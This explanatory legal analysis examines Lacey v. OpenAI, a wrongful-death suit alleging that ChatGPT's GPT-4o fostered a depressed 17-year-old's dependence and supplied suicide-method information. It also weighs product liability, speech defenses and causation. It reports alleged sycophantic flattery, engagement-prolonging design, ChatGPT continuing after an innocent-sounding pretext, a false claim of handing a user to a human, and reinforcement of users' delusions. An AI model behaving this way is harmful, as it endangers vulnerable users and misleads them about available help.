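# The Amaurie Lacey wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI

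## Amaurie Lacey's death and his father's lawsuit

Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Calhoun, Georgia, died by suicide in June 2025. His father, Cedric Lacey, filed a wrongful-death lawsuit, *Lacey v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco Superior Court on 6 November 2025 against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT made his son dependent on it and then gave him information about a suicide method. In the United States, anyone who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text the crisis line 988.

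The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which later grouped the suit with similar cases, lists it as CGC-25-630808. Lacey sued Altman and three OpenAI entities: OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI OpCo, LLC and OpenAI Holdings, LLC. The first is a Delaware corporation and the others are Delaware limited liability companies, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in a companion case against the same defendants. Lacey's lawyers expect to add more defendants once they identify them. Lacey is suing both for his own loss as a father and as his son's "successor in interest", the person who carries on claims that Amaurie could have brought had he lived.

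### The lawyers and the seven suits

The same lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI that day, and the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced them together in a press release. Matthew Bergman founded the Seattle firm in 2021 to sue technology companies under product liability law, which holds manufacturers liable for dangerous products. Its partner in the Lacey case is the Tech Justice Law Project (now also called Tech Justice Law), a litigation and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., led by Meetali Jain. In October 2024, the two organizations brought what they describe as the country's first wrongful-death case against an AI company, over the chatbot Character.AI.

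All seven suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was using this model in the conversations at issue. Courthouse News reported that GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, so a user who changed no settings in spring 2025 would ordinarily have been using GPT-4o. The plaintiffs all allege that OpenAI rushed out a model prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and built it to keep people talking.

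Three of the other suits also concern deaths by suicide: those of Zane Shamblin, 23, of Texas; Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida; and Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon. Living users filed the remaining three. Jacob Irwin, 30, of Wisconsin alleges that ChatGPT praised his theories of faster-than-light travel until he needed inpatient psychiatric care. Hannah Madden, 32, of North Carolina says it posed as divine beings and encouraged her to quit her job, and that she later faced bankruptcy and eviction. Allan Brooks, 48, of Ontario alleges that it convinced him he had made a mathematical discovery that could break the most advanced security systems.

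Amaurie was the only minor among the seven. The Lacey, Enneking and Irwin cases began in San Francisco, and the other four began in Los Angeles. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had already sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August.

### What Cedric Lacey alleges

His father's lawyers say Amaurie first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and everyday questions, though they don't say when he started. They say he later began to confide in it about a deepening depression and suicidal thoughts. The Social Media Victims Law Center quotes one reply he allegedly received, in which ChatGPT wrote "You're not broken or hopeless", offered to talk about anything, and added "No judgment. No BS. Just someone in your corner."

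On 1 June 2025 Amaurie opened four chats with ChatGPT. In the last, which began at 4:18 p.m., he asked for information about a method of suicide, according to the lawyers. ChatGPT hesitated at first, then answered after accepting an innocent explanation, and ended one answer by offering more help. The lawyers quote a further message from Amaurie that left little doubt about what he meant. They allege that even then the exchange set off no alert, nobody at OpenAI learned of it and nobody intervened. They say he used the information to end his life that night.

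The family argues that the supportive language was a cause of what followed because of the way ChatGPT works. *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Tech Justice Law's web page about the case, describes a product that keeps track of past conversations, mirrors the user's emotions, asks follow-up questions to prolong the exchange and responds with affection. A lonely or depressed teenager who gets that response has a reason to confide in the chatbot again, and a little less reason to confide in a parent. The phrase "someone in your corner" presents the software as a person, and "no judgment" sets it apart from people who might judge. The lawyers allege that Amaurie withdrew from other activities and relationships over a period of weeks, so that by 1 June he was putting his questions to a chatbot he trusted as a confidant.

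The quoted words alone are weak evidence for this. A friend or a crisis volunteer might say much the same to a depressed 17-year-old, and nobody would call it manipulation. But the volunteer would also ask about parents or a doctor. The lawyers fault ChatGPT for neither encouraging Amaurie to confide in family or friends nor ending the conversation. However, their quotation in the press release has an ellipsis in the middle, and without the full chat a reader cannot tell whether the missing text is a stray sentence or a suggestion to seek help.

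### The surviving chat and the deleted ones

Nearly everything public about these conversations comes from the plaintiff's lawyers, who were writing to win the case and draw attention to it. Their quotations are probably accurate, since OpenAI is well placed to check them and an invented one would badly damage their case. These risks do less to deter the lawyers from quoting selectively.

Ortutay's Associated Press report, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help. It allegedly told him* (2025), quoted the complaint directly, and The Express Tribune repeated the family's statement that Amaurie had talked with ChatGPT about suicide for weeks. Both reports trace back to the same filing, and press coverage does not add an independent witness.

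The larger difficulty is that Amaurie had deleted most of his chats. The final one, which ChatGPT had titled "Joking and Support", was among the few he left. An authentic transcript could show what he asked and in what order, what ChatGPT answered, how it responded to the explanation he gave, whether it mentioned a crisis line, and when each message was sent. The allegations about this conversation are the most serious factual ones in the case and the easiest to prove or disprove. The title suggests that the conversation also included material that the lawyers' summary leaves out.

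The claims that Amaurie became dependent on ChatGPT in the preceding weeks and withdrew from people because of it are inferences, and most of the direct record from that period is gone. The "someone in your corner" reply must come from a chat that survived in some form, but the lawyers do not date it. If it comes from the last conversation, it shows little about the earlier ones. The lawyers also count four chats on 1 June but describe only the fourth, though they presumably had some trace of the other three.

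Other evidence could fill part of the gap. Relatives, friends and teachers can testify to whether Amaurie stopped seeing people or dropped activities. OpenAI's account records might show how often he used ChatGPT and for how long. None of this would recover the conversations he deleted unless OpenAI still has copies, which it may not.

The lawyers' public account of Amaurie's ChatGPT use is thin compared with their account of the Shamblin case in the same press release. For Shamblin, they have a 69-page transcript of a single night. They also date Shamblin's first use of ChatGPT to October 2023 and contrast an early reply, in which it described itself as just a computer program without feelings, with the endearments that came after GPT-4o's release. Their account of Amaurie's use includes no such comparison of earlier and later replies. It follows the outline they give for all seven people,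 in which ordinary help turns over time into emotional reliance, and adds only one quoted reply and a description of one afternoon.

It is also unclear whether Amaurie's depression came before his reliance on ChatGPT. In the complaint, as quoted by Ortutay, Lacey alleges that the product "caused addiction, depression". According to the press release, Amaurie confided in ChatGPT about a depression that was already deepening. Both can be true if an existing illness grew worse, but a chat in which he describes feeling depressed would not show what caused the depression.

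A transcript cannot confirm the allegation that no alert followed, because it shows only what appeared on Amaurie's screen, not whether an automated filter at OpenAI marked the exchange without anyone acting on it. When the lawyers petitioned on 14 November 2025 for the cases to go before one judge, they wrote that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, had not begun in any of them. They had therefore made the allegation before OpenAI had to produce any internal records in these suits. The family can say that nobody contacted them, but those records would be needed to establish what happened inside the company.

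### Conflicting dates and a doubtful diagnosis

Amaurie died on 2 June 2025 according to Tech Justice Law's page, and on the night of 1 June according to the lawyers' press release. Both could be right if he died after midnight, and on either date he died within hours of the last chat.

A third date is harder to reconcile. Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times*, in a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Lawsuits Allege OpenAI Encouraged Suicide and Harmful Delusions*, wrote that according to the complaint Amaurie had chatted about suicide for a month before his death in August. That would put his death two months after the conversation of 1 June and contradict the lawyers' account of a single afternoon and night. The August date looks like a mistake, either the newspaper's or the complaint's, though a death certificate would settle the question. Both of the lawyers' public accounts point to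 the first two days of June, and Hill's next sentence names Joshua Enneking, who did die in August.

Hill's "month" fits the lawyers' "weeks" and their statement in the coordination petition that the harms in all the cases arose in or after April 2025. On that account, Amaurie's decline took about two months at most, but this doesn't show how long he had used ChatGPT before then.

In the memorandum that led to the Superior Court of California order, the lawyers wrote that Amaurie died as the result of harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". Delusional disorder is a psychiatric condition marked by fixed false beliefs, but the lawyers describe no such beliefs in their account of his chats. They describe a depressed boy who found comfort in a chatbot and got information from it that he should not have had. By contrast, Ceccanti allegedly came to believe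 that ChatGPT was sentient, and Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics.

The phrase "AI-related delusional disorder" is most likely boilerplate, since it appears in the memorandum's summaries of all eight cases, including the earlier Raine case. The lawyers were arguing that the cases had enough in common to go before a single judge, which gave them a reason to describe the injuries in the same words. They also seem to have written in haste. They gave Enneking's age as both 32 and 26, dated the Raine filing to August 2026 in a document from November 2025, and listed wrongful-death claims for Madden and Irwin, who are both alive. On its page listing the complaints, the Tech Justice Law Project mentions delusional disorders only for the survivors.

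So the phrase is poor evidence that Amaurie had delusions, and the lawyers have published no medical finding to support it. It could still complicate his father's case, because proving that ChatGPT gave a depressed teenager dangerous information requires different evidence from proving that it made him lose touch with reality. OpenAI's lawyers would be entitled to ask which theory his father means to pursue.

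### Claims and relief

Lacey sues for wrongful death. He also brings claims for strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its risks. He brings negligence claims on the same two grounds. He bases another negligence claim on California's statute against aiding or encouraging suicide, and he also sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The press release also mentions involuntary manslaughter, but in the coordination petition the lawyers attribute that allegation only to the Shamblin suit. Lacey asks for damages and an injunction, a court order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct.

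## Whether ChatGPT can be treated as a defective product

Lacey's main claims apply product liability law to a chatbot. California courts developed that law in cases about tools, cars and medicines. He has to show that ChatGPT is a product and that either its design was defective or OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. In practice, he also has to show that OpenAI could have built something safer. OpenAI can dispute each point. It can also argue that his complaint is really about ChatGPT's words, which would bring in the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people supply.

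### Product or service

The California Supreme Court adopted strict product liability in 1963, after a power tool injured a man in his home workshop. The usual justification is that a maker can prevent the danger and spread the cost better than an injured user can. The doctrine covers tangible products and not services, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article urging California to extend it to social media features. Someone who sues an accountant over bad advice, for example, has to prove carelessness, which strict liability doesn't require.

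ChatGPT resembles both a product and a service. OpenAI offers the same software to everyone, and by August 2025 it claimed more than 700 million weekly users, according to the lawyers' coordination memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A flaw in GPT-4o could affect all of them, as a bad brake design affects every buyer of a car model. California courts have also extended the word "product" to electricity once it reaches a customer's home. But a ChatGPT user receives no physical object, only text that a remote server generates anew each time, and OpenAI could reasonably call that a service.

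The closest California ruling on this question favors OpenAI. In October 2023, in *Social Media Cases*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court dismissed the product liability claims in the state's coordinated suits over social media addiction but let negligence claims go ahead. She was ruling on the companies' demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint states no valid claim even if everything in it is true. Her ruling does not bind the San Francisco judge. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland handling similar suits, examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed product liability claims over some features, such as weak parental controls.

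In the best-known ruling on a chatbot, Judge Anne Conway in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, interprets the decision as treating the app as a product if the defect lies in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, gives a similar interpretation. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, is more cautious and says the product question "remained open".

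On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the claim may continue. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the design claim continue, but the plaintiff never had to prove it because the parties settled in January 2026. Conway was also applying Florida law. The Lacey plaintiffs can cite *Garcia* as persuasive authority, but a California judge does not have to follow it.

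Courts have not clearly applied product liability law to AI systems, but Congress could do so for future cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to do this, the AI LEAD Act.

### The allegations about GPT-4o's design

In the coordination memorandum, the lawyers make the same design allegations in all eight cases, including Lacey's. They cite sycophancy, human-like empathy, prompts to keep talking, a persistent memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details," and round-the-clock availability, which meant that ChatGPT could take the place of human relationships.

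OpenAI has conceded part of the allegation about sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o. A week later, it said the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic and had validated doubts, fueled anger and reinforced negative emotions. It blamed changes in training that had weakened the signal keeping sycophancy in check, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also said that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and that it released the update because ordinary users seemed to like it, even though some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

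OpenAI's admission that an update made GPT-4o too sycophantic is damaging, but it only partly fits the Lacey case. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, about five weeks before Amaurie's final chat on 1 June. The faulty version might have affected earlier conversations, if he was confiding in ChatGPT by then. To explain the final chat, his father needs evidence that GPT-4o remained too sycophantic after the rollback, which OpenAI's account of one bad update doesn't provide.

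The allegation about memory depends on what kind of account Amaurie had. In April 2025, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory to draw on all of a user's past chats, but only for paying subscribers. Free users began to get a lighter version on 3 June, after his death. Before then, a free account could carry over only a list of saved facts from one chat to the next. If he was not paying, the "persistent memory" was more limited than the lawyers' language suggests.

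### The week of safety testing

In their November 2025 press release, the lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a single week to release GPT-4o before Google could announce its competing Gemini models. Tech Justice Law describes the allegation in the Lacey case more generally, as a claim that OpenAI and Altman bypassed meaningful safety testing and followed a strategy of releasing powerful products and learning from what happened.

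Outside the lawsuits, *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks had about a week for its tests and that some employees thought the process had failed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI's technical report on the model, published that August, described work by more than 100 outside testers that started in early March, two months before the release.

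Both accounts can be true, since they describe different tests. The hurried tests covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Spending more time on them would probably have revealed little about how GPT-4o treated a depressed teenager over several weeks. OpenAI had also updated the model repeatedly between May 2024 and June 2025. The rushed launch may help Lacey persuade a jury that the company put speed ahead of safety, but the decision to release the April 2025 update despite testers' doubts came closer to his son's death and is more closely related to it.

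### Whether OpenAI could have interrupted the chat

The most detailed allegations about safeguards come from other families' complaints. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents in the Raine case allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, direct users to help and flag messages for human review. They say it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. Their *First Amended Complaint* brings design, warning and unfair-competition claims much like Lacey's. When they filed it in October 2025, news reports said they accused OpenAI of relaxing its rules by telling its models in May 2024 to keep conversations about suicide going, after once telling them to refuse to discuss it.

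Shamblin's parents, by contrast, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing their son over to a human when no handoff took place, according to a summary of their complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

The comparison with copyright has some force because it suggests that OpenAI could filter a category of requests when it wanted to. But a request for the full text of a novel looks much the same whoever makes it, while a question about suicide may come from someone in danger, a worried parent, a nurse or a novelist. A filter that catches the first will also obstruct the others. According to the lawyers, though, ChatGPT hesitated at first in Amaurie's last chat, then continued after a message that left little doubt about his purpose. The hesitation would mean that it had some way to detect the danger. A safeguard that reassessed the conversation after that message would have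 obstructed very few people asking for other reasons.

### California's two tests for a defect

California has two tests for a design defect, both from the state Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, and a plaintiff can win under either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury can consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had.

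In a 1994 case about a car's behavior in a crash, the California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. They may not use it where they need experts to explain what the product could have done. The test seems simple to apply to the final chat, since few parents would expect a program their son used for schoolwork to give him information about a suicide method, and fewer still would expect it to continue after he had made his purpose plain. OpenAI can argue that people have no ordinary expectations about how a language model handles ambiguous questions. Lacey can answer that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and that jurors can read the exchange and judge it without knowing any engineering.

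If the judge applies the risk-benefit test, the burden of proof helps Lacey. He must first show that the design caused the death, which is difficult to prove, but OpenAI must then justify the design. The harm is death, and the risk is not remote. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

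OpenAI would argue that human review of private chats intrudes on privacy, and that ending a conversation at the first mention of suicide may abandon someone who has found nobody else to tell. These are good reasons against a crude cutoff, but weaker ones against withholding information about a method while continuing to talk and offering a crisis line, which would keep most of the benefit. Lacey's claim is therefore strongest if he asks for a narrow change. Many more users would lose something they value if OpenAI removed memory or warmth altogether, and he would find it harder to show that either feature did more harm than good.

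### Warnings, negligence and unfair competition

A maker can be liable for not warning about a hidden danger even if the product's design is acceptable. OpenAI knew of at least one of the dangers Lacey describes. In its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, it wrote that users might form social relationships with the model and need less human contact as a result. In March 2025 it published a four-week experiment with the MIT Media Lab, involving nearly 1,000 adults, in which heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. The experiment could not show that heavy use caused the loneliness, and it included no teenagers, but a maker's duty to warn can arise before harm is proven.

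OpenAI might reply that it had disclosed the risk in a technical report, but a 17-year-old or his father would be unlikely to read one, and the standing notice under ChatGPT's text box warned only that it could make mistakes. The warning claim fits the weeks of alleged dependence better than it fits the final chat on 1 June, because telling a suicidal user that the program may give him dangerous information would not protect him.

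Lacey pleads both defects a second time as negligence. This is harder to prove in one respect, because he must show that OpenAI did not test ChatGPT, change it or inform its users as a reasonably careful company would have, whereas strict liability depends on the condition of the product. Evidence about rushed testing therefore matters most to the negligence claims. Those claims may also survive a ruling that ChatGPT is a service. In the social media litigation, Kuhl had rejected the product claims, but in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog describes.

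Lacey's claim under the Unfair Competition Law mainly supports his request for a court order changing how OpenAI operates, because private plaintiffs can get only restitution and an injunction under that law, not damages. A business practice can be "unlawful" under the statute if it breaches another law, such as the one against aiding suicide. Under a rule in place since 2004, Lacey must also show that the practice cost him or his son money or property. A paid subscription would probably satisfy that rule, but if the account was free, he would have little loss to show.

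### Defective design or harmful information

OpenAI's most fundamental objection to treating ChatGPT as a defective product is that the alleged harm came from what Amaurie read, unlike an injury from a power tool. On this view, product liability law does not cover the contents of a text.

The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia when picking wild mushrooms to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the publisher was not strictly liable. It reasoned that the book's paper and binding were a product but its ideas and information were not, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. They suggested that software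 that fails to yield the result it was designed for might also be a product. The decision is a federal court's reading of California law, so state judges may depart from it.

A chatbot differs from the encyclopedia in ways that help Lacey. Putnam published the same pages for everyone and could not know who was reading them, whereas ChatGPT generates each answer for one user and can take account of what that user wrote earlier. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT itself, while Putnam had bought finished copies of somebody else's book. But an answer written for one person resembles individual advice, which the law usually treats as a service, so this tailoring may also make ChatGPT harder to classify as a product.

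OpenAI has made the information argument publicly in another case. After lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT had given factual responses with information available "broadly across public sources on the internet", according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). Availability elsewhere helps determine whether an answer made a difference, but it matters less to a design claim like Lacey's, because a website, unlike ChatGPT, does not keep responding to a boy after he has shown that he is in crisis.

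One way to tell a design claim from an information claim is to consider what the maker would have to change. OpenAI could limit memory or stop prompting users to continue without forbidding ChatGPT to express any particular idea. Reducing sycophancy would change what ChatGPT tells people, although OpenAI might be able to do it without favoring any subject or opinion. In the final chat, the obvious remedy is to withhold certain words. That chat is Lacey's best-documented evidence, but the claim based on it looks most like a complaint about information. Evidence about the features that look most like design would come from the earlier weeks, and most of those chats are gone. Lacey can reduce this difficulty by describing the defect as a missing safeguard that should have responded to a user in danger, whatever the subject of the question.

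### The First Amendment

Character Technologies made the free-speech argument in *Garcia*. It cited older suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reported. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". But she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

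The judge's critics think the answer was already clear. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the case was about a chatbot's words however Garcia's lawyers framed it, and that the Supreme Court's protection of video games should extend to chatbots. The free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some merit because a chatbot's replies consist of language, users seek them out for their meaning, and a government that could freely punish them could control much of what people read.

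Even so, calling the output speech would not end Lacey's case. In the 1988 Osbourne decision, a California appeals court stressed that the musician had not been urging particular listeners to act in a live exchange. The court contrasted his record with a live radio contest that had set teenagers racing to reach a disc jockey. The state's Supreme Court had upheld a verdict against the radio station in 1975. ChatGPT's alleged conversation with Amaurie was live and addressed to him alone, so it is closer to the contest in that respect, though the station had done more to urge its listeners on.

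In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the prosecution of a nurse who had sought out suicidal people online, and held that the state could punish speech that assists a suicide but not speech that merely advises or encourages one. If California judges drew the same line, it would be easier to hold OpenAI liable for the alleged information about a method than for the supportive messages that preceded it.

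### Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". It protects a social network from liability for its users' posts. ChatGPT's answers may not be covered, because OpenAI's system composes them and the statute counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as its provider. OpenAI could argue that the model only rearranges material from its training data and responds to the user's prompts. That argument is strongest when an answer nearly copies a web page, but weak for a message such as "someone in your corner".

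Plaintiffs can also base their claims on ChatGPT's design, regardless of who wrote its words. Courts have allowed some claims against social media companies over the design of their platforms, and according to Mondaq, plaintiffs now argue that human-like design, persistent memory and features that prolong engagement fall outside Section 230 in the same way. Recent California rulings help them. Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that the day before Lacey sued, a state judge again rejected the defense and sent three social media cases to trial. In February 2026, a Santa Clara County judge tentatively did the same in the state's suit against TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). OpenAI starts from a weaker position than those companies because they were at least hosting other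 people's videos and posts.

The two speech defenses are also in tension. The more OpenAI presents ChatGPT's answers as its own protected expression, the harder it is to argue that somebody else provided them. OpenAI can avoid some of this tension by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

### Which defenses OpenAI has raised

OpenAI has used several of these defenses elsewhere. In its November 2025 answer in the Raine case, it invoked Section 230, according to press reports at the time. In September 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a First Amendment defense in litigation over that shooting, which a victim's widow opposed,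 according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

These defenses are still only expected in the Lacey case. Lacey's lawyers predicted in November 2025 that OpenAI would raise them in all eight cases, but the February 2026 coordination order halted any challenge to the complaints until a new judge took over. In July, that judge was still planning how to run the litigation (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

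A federal ruling in another suit against OpenAI also did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The claims include strict liability, negligence and unfair competition, but OpenAI's motion argued only that the federal court should defer to a parallel state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything.

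## Whether ChatGPT's answers legally caused the death

Even if ChatGPT was defective, Cedric Lacey has to prove that the defect caused his son's death. California juries decide causation with the "substantial factor" test. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. In most cases jurors must also find that the harm would not have happened without it.

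The test allows for several causes at once, so OpenAI would not win just by showing that Amaurie was already depressed. But courts long regarded suicide as the dead person's own decision, which relieved everyone else of responsibility.

### When a suicide breaks the chain of causation

The leading California case is *Tate v. Canonica*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1960. A widow and her children alleged that the defendants had threatened and humiliated her husband until he took his own life. The court rejected the defense's argument that suicide always breaks the chain of causation, and it set different rules for intentional and careless conduct.

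If a defendant meant to cause serious distress, and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, the family can recover damages even if the defendant could not have foreseen the death. If the defendant was only careless, the family must show that the carelessness caused a mental illness resulting in "an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide". If the person could still have decided against suicide, it counts as an independent cause and the defendant is not liable.

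The family does not have to prove the "AI-related delusional disorder" mentioned in its lawyers' memorandum. In *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co.* (1978), the California Court of Appeal said it should not matter that the person knew what he was doing, because an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide is itself an unsound condition of the mind. But under the negligence rule, the family would need evidence, probably from a psychiatrist, that Amaurie could not resist the impulse. OpenAI could cite the questions in the final chat as signs of deliberation. A psychiatrist might answer that a person can plan an act and still be unable to resist it.

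The judges in *Tate* did not decide whether a careless defendant is liable for a voluntary suicide that was reasonably foreseeable, and the answer could decide Lacey's case. Defendants usually remain liable when they should have foreseen what another person would do. The court also noted that hospitals can be liable for failing to guard suicidal patients, even when the patients act voluntarily. Lacey's lawyers say his son's messages left little doubt about the danger, which makes foreseeability one of his better arguments.

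The decision also came three years before California adopted strict product liability, so the judges had no reason to consider how their rule would apply to a defective product. Lacey can argue that a suicide should not excuse the maker of a product whose defect is a missing safeguard against suicide.

### Three ways ChatGPT may have contributed

Lacey makes three allegations about causation: that ChatGPT deepened his son's depression, failed to interrupt a crisis, and supplied information about a method.

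The claim about depression fits the negligence rule best because it concerns Amaurie's mental condition. To prove it, his father needs medical records, testimony from people who knew Amaurie, and evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to him in the weeks before he died. Amaurie deleted most of those chats, so his father's lawyers might try to use other users' conversations or tests of GPT-4o instead.

The Supreme Court of California's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) shows how hard it can be to prove what someone was told in private. Kenneth Nally, 24, died by suicide in 1979 after counseling from pastors at his Los Angeles church. His parents wanted to use a recording of one pastor's lecture, made about 18 months later, as evidence of what he had told their son. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude it, partly because the pastor would have adapted his advice to each person.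 ChatGPT also adapts its replies to the user. Tests of the same version of GPT-4o with Amaurie's surviving messages would be better evidence than the lecture, but they could show only what ChatGPT probably told him.

*Nally* is a larger obstacle to the claim that ChatGPT failed to interrupt a crisis. The parents argued that the pastors, who knew their son was suicidal, should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The Supreme Court of California held that counselors who are not therapists have no such duty, even when they can foresee a suicide. It had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only in special relationships, such as that between a hospital and a patient in its care. It also called the connection between the pastors' conduct and the death "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had seen the son in his last weeks, and his parents had rejected advice to hospitalize him.

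OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT had even less control over Amaurie than the pastors had over Nally. But the justices wanted to avoid discouraging free and religious counseling, whereas OpenAI runs a business. They also left room for claims against counselors who present themselves as professionals. Lacey's lawyers say in the coordination memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court that human-like design can lead users to treat chatbots as equivalent to therapists. That is weaker than showing that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a therapist.

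Two justices would have required the pastors to recognize the limits of their competence and advise Nally to get medical care, because he trusted and depended on them. That reasoning would help Lacey, but the majority rejected it. His safer argument is that *Nally* differs from his case because the pastors were accused of doing too little, whereas ChatGPT allegedly gave his son dangerous information.

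Lacey must also show that an interruption would probably have saved his son. Several hours may have passed between the final chat and the death, which would have given a parent or crisis worker time to respond. Lacey would need the transcript, OpenAI's internal records, and testimony from the family about who could have reached Amaurie in time.

The claim about the method depends least on the deleted chats, because that conversation survives. Lacey still needs evidence that his son used the information and would not have died without it. OpenAI would probably reply that he could have found it elsewhere. But even a delay might have mattered, since suicidal crises often pass. A 2002 review of 90 studies by David Owens and colleagues found that only about 7 percent of people who had harmed themselves died by suicide over the following nine years or more. This cannot show what Amaurie would have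 done, but it makes it harder to assume he would have died anyway.

The claim about the method, however, is hard to reconcile with the negligence rule in *Tate*, because information about a method does not by itself cause mental illness. If the suicide was voluntary, the rule would defeat the claim even if Amaurie would have lived without ChatGPT's answers. Lacey therefore has to combine this claim with the poorly documented one about depression, or persuade a court to accept liability for a foreseeable voluntary suicide.

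### The law against aiding suicide

Lacey also relies on section 401(a) of California's Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. According to the memorandum, the families of Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti also cite it, but Adam Raine's parents do not. The allegation appeared again in October 2026, when *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reported three more suits brought by Tech Justice Law.

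Lacey is using the criminal statute to support a negligence claim, a method called negligence per se. Under section 669 of the Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

- The defendant violated a statute.
- The violation caused the death or injury.
- The harm was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent.
- The victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect.

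A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonably prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Lacey does not need a criminal conviction. Suicide is plainly the harm section 401 is meant to prevent, and Amaurie was among the people it protects, so the dispute will be about whether OpenAI violated the section and whether the violation caused his death.

To prove a violation, Lacey must show that someone deliberately aided, advised or encouraged the suicide. Supplying information about a method to a person who has revealed his purpose could count as aid or advice. Intent is harder to establish because ChatGPT is not a legal person, so the intent would have to belong to OpenAI or someone who works there. Lacey's lawyers allege that nobody at the company learned of the conversation, which suggests that no employee deliberately helped Amaurie.

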